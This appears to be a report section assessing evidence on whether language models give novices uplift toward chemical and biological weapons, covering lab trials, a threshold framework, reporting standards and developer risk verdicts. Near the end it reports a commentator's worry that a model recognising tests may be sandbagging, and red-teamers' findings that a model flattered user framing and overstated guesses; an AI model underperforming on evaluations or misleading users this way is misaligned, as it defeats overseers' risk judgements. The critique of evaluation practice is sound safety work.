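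Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model diagnose the failure. Heavier users did no better than lighter ones on the one task with enough successes to analyse, but this is weak evidence against the models because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Trial co-author Joe Torres said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

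The best evidence that the models gave wrong advice comes from a later analysis of the transcripts and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the one task on which the model group did slightly worse than the internet group. Before starting the physical work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task, so poor laboratory skills seemed to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination of choices that could work. The success rate among those people was 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

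This changes the interpretation of the trial considerably. Sixty people in the model group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% in the internet group. The figure is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the others might have failed anyway. And 17 of the 29 who chose correctly still didn't finish. Choosing the wrong materials and having trouble with the physical work both seem to have kept people from finishing, but nobody can work out from this trial how much each contributed.

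Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly written questions better. The team expects that a new trial could show more uplift. More uplift seems likely for the part of the work done at a computer, but nobody has run the trial yet.

A third group, which neither laboratory trial had, would separate the two explanations much better. Its members would get a protocol that experts had already checked by carrying out the harmless task themselves. Suppose 100 beginners in each group try to straighten a bicycle wheel, and 10 succeed with the internet, 15 with a model, and 45 with checked instructions, while 95 of 100 mechanics succeed. More accurate written instructions of that kind could then raise the number of successes from 15 to 45 at most. The gap between 45 and 95 comes from skill, or from help that depends on seeing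 what went wrong.

### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

Brent and McKelvey argue that developers rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that safety assessments based on it are falsely reassuring. They point to a past attacker who carried out complex chemical work, and to earlier attempts to write down the steps of difficult biological work. From these cases they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed, and they argue that a language model can put those things into words. They present their conversations with three models from 2024 as evidence that models already do this.

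The cases show that people can get past the barrier, but not how often they do. A study of a successful attacker will find that the attacker had enough skill, even if 200 people tried and only that one succeeded.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, nine of 153 novices completed the core sequence in at most 156 hours without a teacher, which partly supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the internet group succeeded at one task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Apart from the warm-up, this task had the highest success rates. These results count against the claim, which Olvera comes close to making, that laboratory skill has to come from hands-on mentorship. Some people can apparently teach themselves with videos and repeated attempts.

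But the same result is hard to reconcile with the rest of Brent and McKelvey's argument. If models could already guide motivated users through the work, the people with models should have done clearly better than those without. They did no better on the main measure, even though their models were newer than the ones in the RAND conversations. The trial may be a poor forecast of what an attacker could do, since paid volunteers on a fixed schedule may be less motivated than an attacker and eight weeks is a short time. But these limits don't make a conversation with a model evidence that a user would succeed.

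Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who drew on an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, makes the opposite case in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She thinks people are wrong to conclude that the weapons are easy to make just because the technology has ordinary uses and anyone can buy it. The trial fits her view quite well, since 94% of participants didn't complete the sequence even though the organisers supplied the laboratory, the equipment and every material. The trial is less informative about the state programmes she studied, where the staff were professionals.

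In an older paper, Revill and Jefferson take a position between these two, arguing that information technology has removed some of the need for tacit knowledge. The popularity of YouTube in both groups suggests that they were right and that some of this change happened before language models arrived. Measuring uplift against today's internet leaves out that earlier change.

#### Thin evidence and low risk

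Other researchers question the overall evidence for AI-enabled risk. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and found that they were few, and often speculative and vague about their methods. They knew of no experiment that connected access to information with any later stage of the work. They recommended studying the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of only the information a model can provide.

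This was an accurate description of the research in 2024, and the recommendation was a good one. But Peppin and colleagues also concluded that the available evidence suggested current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. That doesn't follow, because they relied mainly on the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI. Those trials were too small to rule out a substantial effect, so it remained uncertain whether the models increased the risk.

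The physical trials have since filled part of the gap they identified. The results support them on one point, because the effect in the laboratory was smaller than many people had expected from test scores above expert level. But the results don't support the stronger conclusion that models add nothing, since the pooled estimate leans towards a benefit. Neither trial covered the whole process. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Each of these choices probably made success easier than it would be for somebody working alone.

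Claims by the UK government's AI Security Institute seem to point the other way. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model. They also found that people with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as people with only the internet. That comparison measures writing, not laboratory work. For the laboratory tasks, Transformer gives no success rate for people without a model, and some people without one succeeded at hard tasks in Active Site's trial too. The institute's results may therefore not conflict with Active Site's.

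Some of the disagreement may also become outdated, because robots can do some laboratory work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments on a harmless protein and a robotic laboratory carried them out. The cost per gram fell to $422, from a previous best of $698. People chose the goal and the limits, and they improved some of the materials while the model gained new tools, so it is unclear how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The project had no comparison group and no novices. But it shows that a laboratory can sometimes carry out a model's instructions without a skilled person in between, if somebody else has built and maintains the robots.

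### The trials that are missing

No controlled laboratory trial seems to have been published since Active Site's, so there is no such result for any 2026 model. There also seem to be no published trials with experts or in chemistry, though this is less certain. In February 2026, Active Site named PhD students and chemical synthesis as possible extensions of its method, which suggests that it had tested neither. In chemistry, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols, not at laboratory work. The contractor Signature Science (2026) advertises that it designs tests of both biological and chemical laboratory uplift, but it gives no results, so unpublished work may well exist.

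In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the eight-week trial explained why such studies are rare. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, though a benchmark can be run again on every new model. He thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise a trial. Organising this one took a team of four more than a year. Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

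The trial was also slow. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and a developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests in between can be trusted. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. This schedule would make sense only for models that a developer can still restrict after release, which excludes open-weight ones.

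## Turning results into a risk judgement

Suppose a study gives half its participants access to a jailbroken language model, and experts score everyone's protocols on 20 measures. If the model makes no difference and the scores on each measure are independent, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one measure shows a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. People who want to restrict the model and people who sell it could then each cite only the measures that support their position.

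The organisers can prevent both by writing down beforehand which results would lead to a ban. A developer with a dozen test scores, a few expert opinions and perhaps a trial has even more room to choose, and usually wants to release the model. A rule fixed in advance may still be bad, but outsiders can check whether the verdict follows from it.

### A rule tried on 527 people

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out such a rule and applied it to an unreleased model. Seven of the eleven authors did the work at Amazon, and the other four are from the firm Nemesys Insights. They covered the four CBRN domains, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. They report 527 participants, none of them specialists. In chemistry and biology, for instance, participants needed at least one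 relevant college course but could not hold a degree in the field.

Each participant wrote a plan for a hypothetical scenario in one domain, in one of three groups:

| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with internet search | Revises the plan with the model |
| Control | Writes a plan with internet search | Does not take part |
| Treatment | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

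This design gives two estimates. *Generative uplift* is the gain from making a plan with the model, which the researchers measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. *Revisionist uplift* is the gain from improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its own first-day plans. Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

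The main criterion is *material uplift*. The gain on at least one of the graders' measures must be statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested, and must be at least 10% of the scale (10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%). Both conditions must hold for generative and for revisionist uplift.

The other three criteria are that graders rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level, that at least 70% of the plans involve technical instructions from the model, and that the plans look likely enough to succeed. A model crosses the line in a domain only if it meets all four criteria.

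| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Likely enough to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | On both measures |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

In chemistry, graders rated most of the instruction as expert-level, yet the plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. These findings are compatible because the expert-level criterion has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people could have found equally good instruction elsewhere or whether they managed to use it. Instruction in all four domains also met the criterion easily, and Gupta and colleagues call expert-level instruction "a baseline capability, not a differentiator".

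The criterion for technical instructions separates the four domains even less, with scores between 96% and 98%. A program counts a conversation as meeting the criterion if the model's reply contains a word such as "steps" and a word such as "gram", so a bread recipe would pass.

### Where the verdict departs from the rule

The rule requires uplift both in making plans (generative) and in revising them (revisionist). For the radiological domain, the only one with a positive verdict, Gupta and colleagues describe significant generative uplift but mention no revisionist uplift. Their recommendation for follow-up work concerns only the generative kind. They write that the two kinds of uplift went in opposite directions in at least one domain, which they don't name. Technical graders gave radiological plans made with the model a 28% average chance of succeeding, but revised plans only 17%.

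Before accepting the verdict, a reader should look in the paper's results chart for a single measure that passes in both comparisons. If there is none, the rule as written would have cleared the model in all four domains, and the researchers applied a looser one. Loosening the rule would be the cautious choice here, but researchers who can change a rule after seeing the data could also tighten it, which would make a model easier to clear.

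Other inconsistencies look like slips. The group sizes add up to 531 people, not 527. A note under the results gives 70% as the threshold for likely success, while the appendix uses thresholds between 2% and 55%, depending on the domain and measure.

The missing retest data matter more because the retest supported the model's release. Amazon added safeguards after the study, and Gupta and colleagues say that follow-up testing confirmed that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. They give no scores or number of participants for that testing, although they report the earlier, worrying result in detail.

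### What the rule can miss

A rule that requires several conditions at once is good at confirming uplift but bad at ruling it out. If each of four criteria independently detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, the model will meet all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A model that is poor at revising plans could also still help an attacker who needs help making one. For a decision about release, it would be more cautious to count uplift in either making or revising plans, though this would produce more false alarms.

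Correcting for multiple measures also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a study compares 45 people who have a model with 90 who don't, individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers test 30 measures. The threshold for a significant P value falls from 0.05 to about 0.0017. If the model truly adds 10 points on one measure, the researchers will detect it only about one time in six. They are more likely to detect an effect if the model helps on many measures, because they need to find it on only one.

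The 10-point minimum can make a measure useless when success is rare. In biology, technical graders gave the model-assisted plans a 7% average chance of succeeding. Even if the plans made without the model had scored zero, the gain would have been 7 points, too small to meet the minimum. A rise from 1% to 7% would also fall short, although it is a sevenfold increase. Other measures, such as accuracy, could still have met the minimum.

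The estimate for revising plans has a different flaw. The crossover group had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours and a fresh look at its work. No group revised its plans with only the internet, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the model. Inviting the control group back for the second day would have solved this.

The criterion on likely success depends on past plots. Three of 42 recorded radiological plots went as far as using a weapon, so Gupta and colleagues set that threshold at 7%, and the model-assisted plans scored 23%. The chemical threshold is 55%, and the chemical plans scored 11%. The radiological plans would also have failed under the chemical threshold. It is doubtful that a grader's guess about a written plan measures the same thing as the success rate of real plots. This criterion also again lacks a comparison with people who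 didn't have the model.

Despite these problems, the study shows the value of an explicit rule. Readers can raise most of these objections only because Gupta and colleagues published their rule. They say they set the criteria in advance but mention no public registration, which would have let outsiders confirm this.

### What a report should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, model elicitation, model performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of results. It resembles the checklists that medical journals use for clinical trials.

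STREAM concerns only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can satisfy every criterion if the developer describes it fully. The first version also leaves out red-teaming, and its only guidance on uplift trials is preliminary and in an appendix.

Three of its creators then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They chose reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Two analysts usually judged each test separately, and the companies could object before the judgements became final.

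Seven of the 23 criteria were not met by any report. No report contained an example benchmark question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single test.

Omissions like these can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the VCT in which each question had one correct option. SecureBio later tested both models in the test's usual, harder format, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The first result hid an improvement, probably because the easier format had reached its ceiling. In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and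 roughly level on the others. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer publish, before the tests, an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk. The developer wouldn't have to apply this mechanically, but would have to explain any departure from it. This seems a reasonable compromise while nobody knows exactly which scores matter.

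### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 has since succeeded it. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The table compares the published evidence with STREAM's six groups of criteria.

| STREAM group | What Anthropic reports | What is missing or unclear |
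|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Which threshold each test informs, and which scores count as notable | An example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The full scales that experts used for their ratings | The number of VCT questions |
| Elicitation | Time, tools and text allowances for the two design and prediction tests | Which version of the model produced which score |
| Performance | Variation over repeated attempts | The effect of more time alone |
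| Baseline | Virologists for the VCT and 57 specialists for the RNA task | A human baseline for the gene-therapy virus task |
| Interpretation | The weaknesses behind the verdict, and doubts about the evidence | The results that would have reversed the verdict |

The verdict does not follow from the automated tests alone. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability on nearly all of them. For example, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable. Exceeding these benchmarks is not the same as crossing the CB-2 threshold, and Anthropic calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for its judgement.

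The decisive evidence came from people, so it falls mostly outside STREAM's scope. Red-teamers reported that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted the user's framing of a problem and played down obstacles until someone challenged it. It presented guesses as firm estimates and sometimes misstated published findings. These weaknesses bear directly on CB-2 because a team that needs a world-leading specialist needs someone who would notice such mistakes.

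Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any model a 4. This is the closest thing to a decision rule in the published account, but Anthropic doesn't say how many 4s would change the verdict. In chemistry, two experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The ratings average 2, but their median is 3, so the result depends on how they are combined.

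Another exercise suggests the opposite. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agree that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in plant disease.

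That comes close to the question behind CB-2, which is whether a model can replace scarce specialists, but the evidence is weak. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show what the generalists would have achieved without it. With only five teams, even the two specialist teams finishing first and second would happen by chance one time in ten. The specialists were also not necessarily world-leading. Still, Anthropic could have said what result would have counted towards CB-2.

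#### Doubts about the tested version

Anthropic writes in one place that it ran all these evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but elsewhere that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, which the red-teamers also generally used. It suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in that earlier version, so the main evidence that the model falls short may come from a model worse than the released one. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence, but says that similar weaknesses are easy to find in the final version.

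Better elicitation might also have helped. Anthropic reports that improved prompting and software partly remedied the weaknesses, but the lack of ideas and gaps in knowledge remained. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had more time, more text and earlier attempts to learn from, so its scores on the two-hour version are not the best it can do.

A risk judgement that compares a model with its predecessor also needs a fixed description of the threshold. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable but had not significantly improved on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the threshold. That is a fair argument for one release, but it becomes weaker with repetition. If the threshold is 70 points and successive models score 61, 64,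 67 and 71, the fourth crosses it even though each model is only modestly better than the last.

The verdict still seems more likely right than wrong, because experts and non-experts found similar weaknesses. Anthropic also didn't wait for a CB-2 verdict before giving Mythos 5.1 the wider biological safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5. Those safeguards reduce the harm if the verdict is wrong. But readers have to trust Anthropic's summary of what the red-teamers found.

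### How OpenAI reaches its rating

OpenAI relies more on numerical thresholds. For GPT-Rosalind-6, which succeeded GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 30 October 2026, it compared four test scores with the thresholds for its High level. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model exceeded three of the thresholds after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI rated it High.

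This release also provides a rare check on that way of counting. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On what appears to be the tacit-knowledge test, which has a threshold of 80%, the two scored:

| Model | Refusals wrong | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Astra's score in the last column fell from 90% to 85% when it refused less often. The score should have stayed at 90% if Astra had known the answer to every question it refused, so the fall suggests that the adjustment somewhat overstated what Astra knew. The difference is only three questions out of 60, so chance may explain part of it. The unadjusted scores were much further off, since the same underlying model gained 15 points by refusing less. Whether GPT-Rosalind-6 passes the threshold depends on the adjustment, so a report needs to give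 both figures.

On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reports that the original score came from a run with web search, which the comparison models did not have. The correction is small, but readers could not have found the error from the score alone.

OpenAI again chose a High rating in biology and chemistry for the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He says that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose a little overall on those for the Critical level. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi worries that it may be sandbagging, though a slight fall in scores is weak evidence of that. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident that they don't.

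Both companies apply the lower threshold as a precaution and judge that their models stay below the higher one. OpenAI's numbers are easier for an outsider to check, but it is uncertain whether a model that passes its tests could help with a weapon. Anthropic relies on red-teamers who assess that ability more directly, though other experts might disagree with them. A stronger determination would combine both methods, with numerical thresholds for the tests and a stated rule for the experts' ratings.

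### Secrecy and the developer's interest

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Transcripts and test questions may contain dangerous information, published questions can end up in training data, and a full account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the developer's report. For test questions, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with the sensitive parts removed.

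Most of the information outsiders need to assess a risk judgement is not sensitive. A developer can publish the number of graders, the model version tested, the share of refusals, the margin of error and the decision rule without helping anyone make a weapon, so security is not a good reason to leave them out.

Checking matters more because the developer has an interest in the outcome. It chooses the tests, often pays the testers, interprets the results and profits from the release. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and to the drug company Merck, which obscured data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. These cases show what a commercial interest can lead to, but they are not evidence that AI developers have done anything similar. Anthropic volunteered several of the doubts about its evidence.

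A developer's interest in the result affects some verdicts more than others. A precautionary rating at the lower threshold does a developer little harm once the safeguards exist, and may even advertise the model's abilities. A Critical rating from OpenAI would halt further development, at least for a time. Outsiders should therefore look hardest at findings that a model stays below a higher threshold, or that a fix has worked.

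For Mythos 5.1, outside firms built some of the tests and ran the crop-disease exercise, and outside experts took part in the red-teaming. Anthropic also cites separate testing by METR for risks from AI research and development, but it describes no comparable outside review of the whole case on biology and chemistry. That case needs such a review more than a benchmark score does, because it relies on unpublished transcripts and a few experts' opinions.

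An outside statement is worth little if the reviewers saw only a summary. They need the transcripts and individual ratings, enough time to read them, and the right to publish a disagreement. It also matters who pays them. Some of STREAM's creators work at SecureBio and METR, which evaluate models and could supply such statements, so they are not entirely disinterested in recommending them. An outside statement is still the best available way to verify results while keeping the details secret, because the alternative is to take the developer's word.

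### Questions to ask of a published result

1. Which exact version of the model did the researchers test, and which safeguards were off?
2. Does the score count any answer, correct answers or only answers without a serious mistake, and how does it treat refusals?
3. How many attempts, how much time and which tools did the model have, and was its score still rising when the researchers stopped?
4. What did the comparison group have, and did it get the same time?
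5. How many people used the model or graded its answers, and what did they already know?
6. If the researchers found no significant difference, how large an effect could they have missed?
7. Did anyone carry out the work, or did experts only read a plan?
8. Which result would have changed the verdict, and did the researchers write that down before they saw the data?
9. Who outside the company has seen the evidence it withheld, and were they free to disagree in public?
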